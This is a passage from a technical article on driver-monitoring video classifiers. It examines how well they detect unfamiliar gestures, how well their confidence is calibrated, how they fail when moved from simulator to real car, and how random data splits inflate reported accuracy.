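T is the number of repetitions, and p_a,t is the probability of label a in repetition t. Suppose three repetitions on a real phone call give "talking on phone" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.96 and a variance of 0.0001. If an ear scratch gives 0.95, 0.55 and 0.90, the mean is still 0.80, but the variance is 0.0475. The probability for the ear scratch depends heavily on which units are active, which suggests the clip is unfamiliar.

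The best method, which Roitberg and colleagues call selective voting, also uses the outputs for labels that the network did not choose. During training, the system finds which outputs have a steady variance for each known activity. If the variance of the "reading newspaper" output hardly changes across clips of real phone calls, for example, that output gets a vote whenever the network predicts a phone call. A new clip's novelty score is the average variance of the outputs that have a vote for the predicted label. The score therefore rises if the network predicts a phone call but the newspaper output varies more than usual.

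The table shows the test results, averaged over the ten divisions. The first column of figures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown clip gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50%. In the other columns, "unknown" counts as a 25th label. The two methods at the top are older techniques that model where known clips lie in I3D's feature space.

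| Novelty score | AUC | Plain accuracy | Average per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 59.35% | 54.78% | 24.49% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 65.73% | 62.39% | 23.61% |
| Top softmax probability | 81.05% | 74.83% | 44.02% |
| Dropout variance, 100 repetitions | 82.69% | 75.55% | 49.31% |
| Dropout mean, 100 repetitions | 83.60% | 77.39% | 42.71% |
| Selective voting | 84.33% | 77.62% | 57.55% |

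Voting improved the AUC by only 3.28 points over plain softmax. Results varied by about four points between divisions, so a single division would be weak evidence for that gain. The average per label improved much more. Roitberg and colleagues explain that when voting wrongly rejects a known activity, it usually rejects a clip that I3D would have mislabelled anyway.

An AUC of 84.33% also means that in about 16 of 100 such pairs, the known clip got a higher novelty score than the unknown one. The average does not show which activities caused these errors. In one division, the unknown activities used for tuning were drinking, putting on sunglasses, reading a magazine, working on a laptop and taking a laptop from a backpack. Reading a magazine closely resembles reading a newspaper, which was a known activity in that division. The scratched ear poses a similar problem, but the study gives no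 separate score for reading a magazine. All ten hidden activities in each division also came from Drive&Act's list of deliberate tasks, which includes no idle gestures such as scratching.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A second remedy keeps the closed list of labels and tries to improve the network's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If the network is only 60% confident that the driver is phoning, the car can withhold the warning. This works only if the network is well calibrated, so that about 60% of the labels it assigns with 60% confidence are correct.

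Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, measured the calibration of I3D and P3D ResNet on Drive&Act. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts clips into ten equal ranges of confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_i (n_i / N) · |acc_i − conf_i|

Here n_i is the number of clips in range i, N is the total number of clips, acc_i is the share of clips in the range that the network labels correctly, and conf_i is its average confidence on them. Suppose a network labels 100 clips. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 98% and its accuracy is 75%, a gap of 23 points. For the other 20, its average confidence is 65% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 5 = 19.4%.

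On test clips of drivers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.97% for I3D and 21.09% for P3D ResNet, mostly because of overconfidence. According to the study, this overconfidence comes from training. Once a network labels nearly all the training clips correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. It makes more mistakes on new drivers, but its probabilities remain high.

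Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits in the ear-scratching example become 2.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability of a phone call falls from 92.6% to 71.6%. Dividing by a positive number leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so the prediction is still a phone call. But the probability is now below the 75% threshold that Ahsani and Khalaj use for alerts, so it would not trigger one.

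Roitberg and colleagues then replaced the single temperature with one that depends on the clip. Their method, CARING (Calibrated Action Recognition with Input Guidance), adds a small calibration network that takes the main network's internal features and returns a temperature of at least 1, so it can lower confidence but never raise it. They froze the main network and trained the calibration network on validation clips that the main network had not trained on, because the main network makes a realistic number of mistakes on such clips. Confident mistakes increase the loss, so the calibration network learns to return higher temperatures for clips similar to those the main network confidently misclassified.

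The table gives the ECE on test clips before and after each correction.

| Network | Activities | Uncorrected | One temperature | CARING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | All 34 | 15.97% | 8.55% | 6.02% |
| P3D ResNet | All 34 | 21.09% | 6.41% | 5.26% |
| I3D | Rarer 17 | 43.32% | 32.38% | 23.60% |
| P3D ResNet | Rarer 17 | 37.25% | 21.09% | 19.92% |

CARING reduced I3D's expected calibration error (ECE) by almost two thirds and P3D ResNet's by three quarters. Neither correction makes a network more accurate, and P3D ResNet ended up with the lower ECE despite being the less accurate of the two.

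Confidence remained much too high for rare activities, even after CARING's correction. I3D recognised none of the evaluated clips of opening a backpack, yet its average confidence on them was 98.82%. CARING lowered that to 82.69%. Opening a backpack has a label and 27 samples in the dataset. There is little reason to expect the correction to work better for an ear scratch, which has no label.

### When the calibration clips share the shortcut

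Both remedies can fail on a gesture that resembles a known action. Take again the 1,000 clips of a hand near the ear, 950 of which show phone calls, and suppose that the validation clips have the same proportions. A network that relies entirely on the gesture cannot distinguish the 50 other clips from the calls. If it gives all of them a phone-call probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

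which is lowest at p = 0.95. Calibration would therefore move an overconfident 99% down to 95%. At that point, the network is right about 95% of these clips with 95% confidence, and its ECE on them is zero. In cars where only half of such gestures are calls, the same network is right half the time, and its ECE is 45%. The calibration data contained the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the shortcut passed as well-founded confidence.

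Roitberg and colleagues acknowledge that calibration works as long as the test data roughly resemble the validation data, and that finding mistakes among known activities is a different task from finding new activities. They also warn that dataset biases could lead a model to misread a hand moving towards the mouth as eating.

CARING could improve on a single temperature if I3D's features still contain some information about whether the hand holds a phone. The calibration network could then learn from the 50 exceptions to lower the confidence for empty hands. But its only input is those features, so if training has removed the difference between a phone and an empty hand, no temperature it computes can restore it.

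Monte-Carlo dropout has the same weakness because it also starts from I3D's features. If a scratch and a phone call produce the same features, switching off the same units gives the same probabilities for both. Their means, variances and voting scores therefore match, and the scratch looks no more novel than an ordinary phone call. In practice, the features are unlikely to be identical. A scratching hand moves back and forth while a hand holding a phone stays fairly still, and I3D can detect that difference if it was useful in training. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

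Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the tools but left that question largely open. *Latent Uncertainty Representations for Video-based Driver Action and Intention Recognition* (Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on uncertainty in driver video. For general video, Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) studied networks that learn new actions from a few examples. Common open-set techniques brought only marginal gains on five datasets, but adding a component that learns to reject unknown actions did much better without reducing accuracy on known ones.

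*Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) arranges activities from sensor recordings in a hierarchy and places an unknown activity at the nearest branching point. A driver monitoring system built this way might report "hand near head" without deciding whether the driver is making a call or scratching. It could also place the scratch under phone use if the two gestures have similar features.

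A model that describes the driver in free text could report a gesture that is not on a list of labels, such as scratching an ear. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* tested such models on written descriptions of Drive&Act clips and found that they could not reliably describe fine-grained activities. Additional training on these descriptions raised a model's score from 66 to 76.

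In the missing experiment, researchers would film the same drivers making calls and scratching their ears, then count how many of each the system rejects. Köpüklü and colleagues' test videos already include people touching their face or hair, but the published scores combine those clips with 15 other unseen actions.

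## From simulator to real car: a wrist position instead of a phone

All the I3D results so far come from the parked Audi where the network's training clips were recorded. If people in those recordings tend to hold a phone at the same angle to the camera, a network can rely on that angle, and no test in the same car will reveal this. Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023), in *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, tested the network in a different, moving car, where it recognised phone calls less often than random guessing would.

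### Seven people on a campus test lane

The car belonged to Johannes Kepler University Linz and steered itself along a test lane on the campus. A second person sat in the passenger seat with a joystick that could brake the car. Seven people, two women and five men, switched on the automation and then used a phone, talked on it, drank, read a magazine, newspaper or book, or sat still. The label for sitting still, "driving/sitting still", also covers the times when they steered by hand. A webcam on the passenger door recorded about 101 minutes of colour video, which the researchers cut into 1,987 clips of up to three seconds, as in Drive&Act.

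They used none of these clips for training. They had trained their I3D on the ten training drivers in one split of Drive&Act, and they removed from its last layer the labels for activities that don't appear in the new recordings. This left six labels, so the network could no longer predict "eating", for example.

Drive&Act has no separate label for reading a book. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues included the activity to see how the network would handle an unfamiliar object, and they considered "reading magazine" or "reading newspaper" the ideal answer.

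### A drop of 43 points

| Activity | Simulator | Real car | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading magazine | 73.91% | 20.34% | 53.6 |
| Talking on phone | 52.94% | 8.52% | 44.4 |
| Reading newspaper | 98.03% | 54.72% | 43.3 |
| Driving or sitting still | 99.01% | 55.76% | 43.3 |
| Drinking | 100% | 60.40% | 39.6 |
| Using phone | 90.36% | 56.70% | 33.7 |
| Reading book | no label | 69.49% | n/a |
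| Published average | 85.7% | 46.56% | 39.1 |
| Average of the six shared activities | 85.7% | 42.7% | 43.0 |

The published simulator average covers six activities, while the real-car average covers seven. The extra activity, reading a book, has the highest real-car score, 69.49%, probably because it was scored by an easier rule. The network had no label for reading a book, so presumably a clip counted as correct if the network assigned it to either of the other reading labels. Without this activity, the real-car average is 256.44 / 6 = 42.7%, and the drop from the simulator is 43 points rather than 39.

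The magazine result, on the other hand, looks worse than it is. I3D labelled 39% of the magazine clips as newspaper reading and 7% of the newspaper clips as magazine reading. If either label counted as correct, the scores would be about 59% for magazines and 62% for newspapers, not far from the score for books. That confusion may not matter if the system only has to detect whether the driver is reading.

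The most puzzling result is for phone calls, which I3D labelled correctly 8.52% of the time, when random guessing among six labels would be right 16.7% of the time. It labelled 46% of the calls as sitting still and 27% as drinking. A network that was only guessing should score near chance, so something in these clips drew it towards the wrong labels. Calls were already its weakest activity in the simulator, at 52.94%, although that figure may rest on very few clips, since 9 correct out of 17 would give the same percentage.

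These errors are missed calls, the opposite of mistaking an ear scratch for a phone call. They also rule out the simplest version of the shortcut, in which the network treats any hand near the ear as a phone call. Such a network would have labelled most of the real calls correctly, since callers hold a hand there. If I3D relied on the arm, it must have used a narrower cue than a hand near the ear.

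### The bright area around the wrist

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues looked for that narrower cue with Grad-CAM heat maps, averaged over time as in the Drive&Act study. In correctly labelled clips, the maps mostly highlighted the hands and the objects in use. In one correctly labelled phone call, however, the map highlighted the area around the wrist. In a call that I3D labelled as drinking, the map highlighted the driver's hands.

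The researchers infer that I3D recognises both actions from certain wrist and hand patterns and gives little weight to the phone or the bottle. That would be movement bias, and it could explain the 8.52%. A model that learned to recognise calls from how ten people bent their wrists in a simulator would miss callers who bend theirs differently, or whose wrists look different from a new camera position.

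The pattern of errors supports this reading, since a network that ignored the object would be expected to confuse phoning with drinking.

The heat maps are weaker evidence than they seem. I3D reduces a 224 by 224 pixel picture to a 7 by 7 grid by its last convolutional layer. If the maps come from that layer and the picture spans about 1.5 metres at the driver's seat, each cell is roughly 20 centimetres across, enough to cover a wrist, a hand and much of a phone. A bright patch centred on the wrist therefore does not rule out that the model is using the phone. The published maps are also single examples, and correctly labelled calls are unusual in this dataset.

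The researchers also suggest that the phones and bottles in Linz may have looked different from those in Drive&Act. I3D might have learned to recognise the simulator's phones and relied on the hand only when the phone was unfamiliar. Its errors in the real car would look much the same, but the remedy would be simpler, since adding more kinds of phone to the training data might be enough. Covering the phone in the simulator clips would help to separate the two explanations, because if I3D still recognised those calls, it could do so without seeing the phone even in the simulator.

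### What else changed with the car

Two of the explanations Morales-Alvarez and colleagues offer also apply to the simulator, so neither alone can account for the drop. One is that 3D convolutional networks shrink the picture as they process it, which can erase small objects such as phones. I3D does this to simulator clips too. The lost detail may explain why it recognised only about half of the simulator calls, but it explains the further fall to 8.52% only if the phones were smaller or harder to see in the webcam's picture.

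The other is class imbalance. Roitberg, Seibold and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Decision-Level Fusion for Multimodal Driver Behaviour Understanding*, also note that sitting still has the most examples in Drive&Act. If an unfamiliar car leaves the network with little usable evidence, it should mislabel clips of all kinds as sitting still, and in Linz it did this with some clips of nearly every activity. Class imbalance could therefore explain the 46% of calls labelled as sitting still without a shortcut. The 27% labelled as drinking are harder to explain this way, because drinking is not overrepresented like sitting still.

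People also behave differently in a moving car. Sabry, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2024), in *Automated Vehicle Driver Monitoring Dataset from Real-World Scenarios*, describe the participants in Drive&Act as noticeably more relaxed than people in a moving automated vehicle. In their own recordings, one driver kept looking up from a newspaper to check the surroundings. A three-second clip that shows only the upward look may still be labelled "reading newspaper", although the driver looks much like someone sitting still.

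Lighting and the sensor can also affect accuracy. Roitberg and colleagues note that colour cameras are more sensitive to illumination than depth cameras, and the Linz videos are in colour and include changing daylight. In *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025) trained two video transformers on near-infrared clips from one camera position in Drive&Act and tested them on colour clips from the same position. The car and the tasks stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 87.54% to 35.96% for one network and from 88.95% to 41.99% for the other.

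Those losses are larger than the one in Linz, and they occurred without any change in how people held a phone. The comparison is limited because Morales-Alvarez and colleagues designed their recordings to match a sensor in Drive&Act, so their sensor gap was probably smaller. Even so, a drop of 43 points is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. Bhalla and colleagues' networks recovered to between 87% and 89% after further training on unlabelled colour clips, so the colour video had contained enough information.

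Finally, the dataset has only seven participants. It contains about 284 clips per activity, but successive three-second clips from one phone call are nearly identical. If everyone phoned for about the same time, each person supplied about 14% of the call clips, and two people with an unusual grip could account for all the calls labelled as drinking. Results did differ greatly between participants. For one of them, I3D recognised phone calls better than other phone use, the reverse of the overall result.

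### Movement outside the window

The heat maps for some misclassified clips highlighted the middle of the cabin or the area outside the car, rather than the hands or an object. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues presume that I3D was responding to movement that its training data lacked.

The mechanism is plausible because a 3D filter that responds to an edge moving left will respond whether the edge belongs to a forearm or to a tree passing the side window. In the parked Audi, most nearby movement came from the driver, so training did little to teach the network to distinguish the two. Drive&Act did have screens around the car showing a moving road, but they didn't reproduce the swaying and shifting sunlight of a real drive.

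This fault differs from the reliance on wrist position. If the training clips contained no passing scenery, I3D cannot have learned it from them as a shortcut. The unfamiliar scenery seems to have disrupted the network, which is distribution shift without a demonstrated spurious correlation.

Recordings of ordinary driving give mixed evidence on whether movement outside the car harms a model's performance. Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025), in *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, used footage of the driver and the road, filmed at the same time by cameras in people's own cars. They trained three networks to sort five-second clips into six categories, including grooming, a turned head and a stopped car. They trained each network twice, once on the driver's view alone and once with the road view stacked above it in the same picture.

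| Network | Driver view only | With road view |
|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 53% | 46% |
| SlowOnly | 43% | 53% |
| X3D-M | 55% | 53% |

SlowFast has one branch that processes a few frames to capture appearance and another that processes more frames to capture motion. SlowOnly has only the appearance branch. Dontoh and colleagues suggest that the moving road interfered with SlowFast's motion branch, which would fit the failures in Linz.

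But besides changing the amount of movement, stacking made the driver smaller in the input, because both views had to share 224 by 224 pixels. That alone could hurt a network that depends on small hand movements. The road view also helps with some answers, because a motionless road is good evidence that the car has stopped. This may explain part of SlowOnly's gain of about ten points. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and here counts all categories equally, rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, so the benefit was probably concentrated in a few categories.

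The training data for these networks also included road movement, whereas I3D in Linz was not exposed to real traffic scenery until the test. More realistic recordings would therefore not automatically remove the interference that Dontoh and colleagues suspect.

### Training in the moving car

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues proposed two remedies. One was to train on a wider range of phones, bottles, cups and similar objects. The other was to include the movement of a real car, either by recording more naturalistic video or by altering existing clips to imitate that movement.

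The Linz group tried real recordings first. Sabry and colleagues filmed 17 people in the same research car, in sun and under cloud, for 200 minutes in total. They kept the activities fairly balanced, with each making up 9.4% to 16.8% of the data. After merging the three kinds of reading into one label, they trained I3D on 15 participants and tested it on the other two.

I3D now recognised driving, sitting still and reading in 100% of cases, phone calls in 83%, and drinking and using a phone in 50% each. The average is 80.5%, but it is not directly comparable with the previous year's 42.7%, because merging the reading labels made the task easier and there were only two test drivers, even fewer than the earlier seven. The round percentages also suggest a tiny test, since 83% is what five correct out of six would give.

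After the new training, at most 17% of phone calls could have been misclassified as sitting still, compared with 46% before. The drop is consistent with class imbalance and the unfamiliar car having caused most of the earlier errors, but the new training changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Phone calls and drinking were confused again, but in the opposite direction. I3D mistook drinking for talking on the phone, which Sabry and colleagues attributed to the hand being close to where a caller would hold it and the bottle being mostly hidden. Drinking and phone calls had almost equal shares of the data (13.2% and 12.7%), and the training and test clips came from the same car, so this confusion can occur without class imbalance or a change of car. A network that relied on the position of the hand would make this mistake, but a person who could not see the bottle might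 make it too.

I3D also labelled some phone use as driving, which the researchers attribute to hidden phones and to hands close to the steering wheel. The second reason amounts to position bias. The phone users held the phone where a driver's hands normally go, so hand position misleads the network even when it has trained on the right car.

Li and colleagues' DAOS dataset is closer to the remedy of adding object information. It contains 9,787 clips of 44 people and marks the positions of more than 2.5 million instances of 15 kinds of object. Some of these kinds, such as cigarettes and headphones, are missing from many earlier datasets. Their network combines separate descriptions of the action, the object and the relation between the object and the person, and it outperformed the comparison models on DAOS. But Li and colleagues recorded DAOS in a cabin simulator, with a curtain and lamps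 to imitate day and night. Their result supports using object information, but it doesn't show that this would have helped a model recognise the phone calls in Linz.

Bhalla and colleagues tested networks trained on Drive&Act on the simulator recordings of Köpüklü and colleagues, without further training, so they did not test transfer to a real road. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached at most 9.89% accuracy. Their method, which combines several camera views with adaptation to colour video, raised this to 24.94%, still far below the roughly 89% that the same kind of network reached on Drive&Act.

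Most recently, *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* added training on written descriptions of Drive&Act clips. It measured the rise from 66 to 76 on a different dataset, the Driver Monitoring Dataset (DMD), which includes recordings from real vehicles as well as a simulator. The paper therefore reports the rise as good generalisation.

Each of those two scores is the average of four ratings from 0 to 100, which another language model gives for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance. On detailed descriptions of Drive&Act itself, training raised the accuracy score from 45.78 to 73.55. On DMD, completeness rose from 45.10 to 66.25, but accuracy barely changed, going from 71.35 to 71.04. The model wrote fuller descriptions of the new drivers without becoming more accurate about what they were doing. It also received only about one frame per second, which captures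 little of the movement that distinguishes similar actions.

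## Familiar drivers, cameras and cars: State Farm and 100-Driver

The test in Linz changed the car, the camera and the people at once. With a larger dataset, researchers can change one of these at a time by choosing which recordings to train on and which to test on. That choice can also hide a shortcut. Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test examples that the model will not have in real use. This happens easily with driver video, because each recording yields many similar pictures.

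The American insurer State Farm released a widely used dataset in 2016 for a Kaggle competition. It has 22,424 labelled frames of ten activities, including phone calls with either hand, texting, drinking, and "hair and makeup". The frames come from videos of only 26 drivers, filmed by a dashboard camera in a fixed position. Models trained on State Farm label single images rather than video clips, but the same leak occurs with clips too.

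### How a random split gives away the label

On average, State Farm has about 86 frames of each driver doing each activity. Suppose driver 7 texts in one continuous take and the dataset includes 86 frames of it. A random 80/20 split of all frames in the dataset would put about 69 of these frames in the training set and 17 in the test set.

Each of a test frame's two neighbours in the video then has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. That neighbour shows the same shirt, head angle and sunlight on the seat, and it is labelled "texting". A network that has memorised the neighbour can label the test frame by resemblance, even if it has learned nothing about texting.

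The cue is the recording, meaning one driver in one take. The driver's identity alone would not be enough, because each driver does several activities. If r is the recording and y the label, P(y|r) is close to 1 in both the training set and the test set, so a rule based on r scores nearly 100%. The rule is useless in a customer's car, where none of the 26 drivers' recordings appears. The random test set cannot reveal this shortcut because the same correlation holds there.

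Video clips leak in the same way. A two-minute phone call cut into three-second pieces gives 40 clips. After an 80/20 random split, 96% of the test clips (excluding the first and last of the call) again have an adjacent clip in the training set. If the clips overlap, the two sets also share frames. In Open-Drive&Act, 60% of the clips of known activities went into training, so the figure is 84% if the split ignored who was driving.

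The usual remedy is a driver-disjoint split, which keeps all of a driver's recordings on one side, as the main Drive&Act benchmark does.

### Five drivers held out

In *Keep Your AI-es on the Road*, Mofid, Bayrooti and Ravi (2020) describe making this mistake and correcting it. They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on photographs, and trained new final layers on State Farm with a random 80/20 split. The results seemed "too good" to them, and they realised that the two sets were nearly the same. They then put all the frames from five randomly chosen drivers in the test set and trained on the other 21. They give no score for the random split, so we don't know how far the score fell.

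On the five new drivers, the network had an F1 score of 0.577. Mofid and colleagues tried to raise it by adding altered copies of the training images. Some copies had blurred faces, to make the network less likely to memorise the 21 drivers. Others had everything except skin-coloured areas blacked out, to make the network rely more on posture. A third kind had random rotations and changes in colour and brightness.

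| Training images | F1 on five new drivers |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 0.577 |
| With skin-only copies | 0.556 |
| With face-blurred copies | 0.604 |
| With rotated and recoloured copies | 0.636 |
| With rotated, recoloured and face-blurred copies | 0.657 |
| With all the copies | 0.662 |
| Faces blurred in both training and test images | 0.546 |

The best result beats the baseline by 0.085, or about 15%, but ordinary rotation and recolouring account for 0.059 of that gain. Face blurring added another 0.021 and skin segmentation 0.005, which is too little to mean much with a single group of five test drivers. The altered copies also made the training set up to four times as large. The study is therefore only weak evidence that hiding faces and backgrounds removes a shortcut.

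Blurring the faces in the test images as well made the network perform worse than the baseline. Mofid and colleagues conclude that the face contains information the network needs, perhaps the direction of the eyes. Blurring removes information that identifies the driver, but also information that helps to show whether the driver is talking to a passenger.

Skin segmentation has a similar drawback. It blacks out the steering wheel, which Mofid and colleagues suspect the network needed, and would usually black out a phone too. A phone call would then appear as only an arm and a face, so these copies could even encourage movement bias. The researchers add that their colour thresholds work less well on people of colour.

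Mofid and colleagues also report that the baseline network recognised grooming ("hair and makeup") only 26.1% of the time and confused it with the two kinds of phone call 35.6% of the time. They describe their confusion matrix in two incompatible ways, so it isn't clear whether the network labelled grooming as calls or calls as grooming. They attribute the errors to a shortage of training images for grooming, but that activity had only about 20% fewer images than the median. With all the altered copies, recognition rose to 41.28%.

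Test results can depend on which five drivers are held out, and 26 drivers allow 65,780 different groups of five. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend leave-N-driver-out cross-validation, which repeats the test with different drivers held out. They compared existing methods on State Farm and on driver videos from the AI City Challenge, and found that the choice of split and the choice of metric both significantly affected the results. They also complain that many papers leave out details such as the split, which sometimes inflates the reported accuracy.

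### A random split in 2025

In December 2025, *C-DIRA* (Inoshita, 2025) still split State Farm at random, with the same proportions of each activity on both sides, and reported 99.2% accuracy for a new lightweight network. The paper acknowledges that the same drivers may appear on both sides and explains that the dataset does not provide driver identities. However, Mofid and colleagues describe a file supplied with the images that lists a driver number next to each image's label, and they used those numbers for their split.

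The difference between 99.2% and the F1 of 0.662 on new drivers may not be due to leakage alone, because Mofid and colleagues trained only the last layers of an older network, which limits what it can learn. They would have had to report results on both splits for the same network to show how much the leak raised the score.

Inoshita tries to keep the network from relying on the driver's identity. The method sorts the training images into 30 clusters of similar appearance, which stand in for the missing identities. During training, a second classifier learns to predict an image's cluster from the network's features. A gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the gradient that this classifier passes back, so the classifier gets better at predicting clusters while the features change to make the clusters harder to predict. If this works, the features will contain less information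 about appearance.

Without this step, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.7%, a difference of about 11 of the 2,242 test frames. Inoshita takes the drop as evidence that the step helps with unseen drivers, but a random split probably contains none, so the result cannot show this. A standard MobileNetV3, which is a small network, scored 99.5% on the same split, slightly better than C-DIRA.

A second experiment held out one cluster at a time, and C-DIRA was clearly better than MobileNetV3 on the small clusters. This is a harder test than the random split, but one driver's frames may fall into two clusters, which would leave near-duplicates of the test frames in the training set. Inoshita also notes that the clusters may not match the real differences between drivers and surroundings.

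### 100-Driver: camera, vehicle and night

A driver-disjoint split of State Farm still has the same camera position in the training and test sets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *100-Driver*, a dataset in which the camera and the vehicle can change too. They filmed 100 people in two sedans, two SUVs and a van, with four cameras running at once from the front-left, front, front-right and right-hand side. A safety officer called out activities in random order, without telling the drivers how to perform them. The dataset has 470,208 images with 22 labels, in colour by day and near-infrared by night.

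The random order matters. If every driver had phoned first and drunk last, the changing daylight could have become a clue to the activity.

Wang and colleagues defined four settings. The figures below are for ResNet-50, and guessing among 22 labels would give 4.5%.

| Setting | What differs in the test | Accuracy by day |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Drivers | 77.3% (side camera) |
| Cross-camera | Drivers and camera position | 50% (front-left to front) |
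| Cross-vehicle | Vehicle type | 36.2% (sedan to SUV), 5.2% (sedan to van) |
| Cross-modality | Colour by day, infrared by night | very low at night |

A network trained on the front camera's own images reached 68% on the same test images, compared with 50% for the network trained on another camera's images. The change of viewing angle therefore lowered the score by 18 percentage points, and the loss grew as the angle between the two cameras widened. The four cameras recorded the same moments, so the activities, objects and lighting in the cabin were identical.

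Accuracy in the van was close to guessing, perhaps because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, sedans and SUVs have similar interiors and a van does not. However, they added the van late in the project and recruited new participants for it, so the effect of the vehicle is hard to separate from the effect of new people. They also trained networks on one Mazda and tested them on other individual vehicles, and accuracy was again lower than for networks trained on all of the vehicles.

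Wang and colleagues tried five domain adaptation methods for the change from day to night. These methods add unlabelled images from the new setting to the training data and steer the network towards features that are similar in both settings. Two of the methods came close to or beat a network trained on labelled night images. So the night images contained enough information to recognise the activities, as the colour clips had in the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues. Before a manufacturer can use these methods, somebody has to collect images from each new setting.

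### From one dataset to another

A cross-dataset test changes the people, the car, the camera and the recording script all at once. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier*, ran such tests across State Farm, a dataset from the American University in Cairo (AUC), and a version of 100-Driver reduced to comparable labels. They suspected that windows, mirrors and control panels mislead the networks, because these differ greatly between datasets.

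They propose a different last layer. Ordinary softmax makes the labels compete for a total of 100%. The new classifier instead gives each label five outputs, which spread a vote over the scores 1 to 5, and the label's final score is the average:

t_i = Σ_j j · s_ij

Here s_ij is the share of label i's vote that goes to score j. If "drinking" has shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, its score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.9. In training, the correct label's vote should centre on 4. The target for each wrong label varies randomly between 0 and 2.5, even for the same image, which should make it harder for the network to learn a confident rule based on the background.

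The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

| Training data | Test data | Softmax, from scratch | Softmax, pretrained on photographs | New classifier, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | State Farm | 43.83% | 60.85% | 65.80% |
| 100-Driver | State Farm | 44.46% | 56.89% | 71.41% |
| AUC and 100-Driver | State Farm | 60.34% | 75.18% | 81.68% |
| State Farm and 100-Driver | AUC | 51.50% | 60.78% | 63.20% |
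| State Farm and AUC | 100-Driver | 55.27% | 67.43% | 72.60% |

Duan and colleagues report a gain of 21.34 points on State Farm, from 60.34% to 81.68%. Pretraining on photographs accounts for 14.84 of those points and the new classifier for 6.50. Adding a second driver dataset, 100-Driver, to AUC in the training data raises the pretrained softmax network from 60.85% to 75.18% on State Farm, a gain of 14.33 points. More varied recordings seem to help more here than the new classifier does.

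Grad-CAM heat maps often highlight the background for the softmax network, and less so for the new classifier. Duan and colleagues also pasted a conspicuous patch from the rear-view mirror area into the test images, added random speckle, and measured how much accuracy fell.

With weak speckle, the new classifier lost less accuracy than softmax, which the researchers interpret as robustness. With strong speckle, softmax lost less, which they call false robustness and attribute to its attention to the background. If a smaller drop in accuracy counts as robustness for one network and false robustness for the other, the experiment can hardly contradict the hypothesis. A patch that appears in every image also gives no information about the activity, so it is unclear why it would protect a network's accuracy. Altering the image is the right kind of test, but this version doesn't establish that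 the predictions were based on the background.

### Taking the camera out of the features

*Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning* (Celona, Bianco and Napoletano, 2026) addresses the camera problem with a network called DBMNet. It uses feature disentanglement to separate information about the driver's activity, which the task needs, from information about the camera position, which it should ignore. DBMNet trains on images from three of the cameras in 100-Driver and then labels images from the fourth.

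An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a list of features, f. A small classifier then estimates from f how much the picture resembles each training camera's view. DBMNet has also learned, for each camera, a list of multipliers that strengthen or weaken individual features. It mixes these lists according to the estimated view and applies the mixture:

w = Σ_v p_v Q_v

f̂ = w × f

Here p_v is the probability of camera v, Q_v is that camera's list of multipliers, and the second formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Only f̂ goes to the activity classifier.

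Suppose one feature represents a raised forearm and another represents a window frame that is prominent from camera 1. Their multipliers are 1.0 and 0.1 for camera 1, and 0.8 and 0.9 for camera 2. For a picture that looks 90% like camera 1 and 10% like camera 2, the mixed multipliers are 0.98 for the forearm and 0.18 for the window frame. If the features start at 2 and 5, the forearm feature barely changes, to 1.96, while the window frame feature drops to 0.90.

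Nothing in those formulas forces the multipliers to suppress window frames. That comes from training on images in threes: an anchor image a, an image sa of the same action from another camera, and an image sv of another action from the same camera. For each three, the loss includes the term

δ + D(f̂_a, f̂_sa) − D(f̂_a, f̂_sv)

where D is the distance between two lists of features and δ is a constant. The term shrinks as a phone call seen from the front moves closer to a phone call seen from the side, and further from drinking seen from the front. A second term does the reverse for the original features f, so that the small classifier can still recognise the camera.

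Celona and colleagues checked how much camera information remained after disentanglement. They averaged the features of each training camera and assigned new images to the camera with the nearest average. This simple classifier was 21.07 points less accurate, on average, with the disentangled features f̂ than with f. DBMNet's own camera classifier was 98.54% accurate. If the simple classifier's accuracy with f was close to that, it could still identify the camera for about 77% of images with f̂, compared with 33% for guessing among three cameras. So DBMNet reduced the camera information but probably did not remove all of it. The same check would work for drivers. If a simple classifier can identify the driver from the features, the network has kept information that could support a shortcut, though it may not use it.

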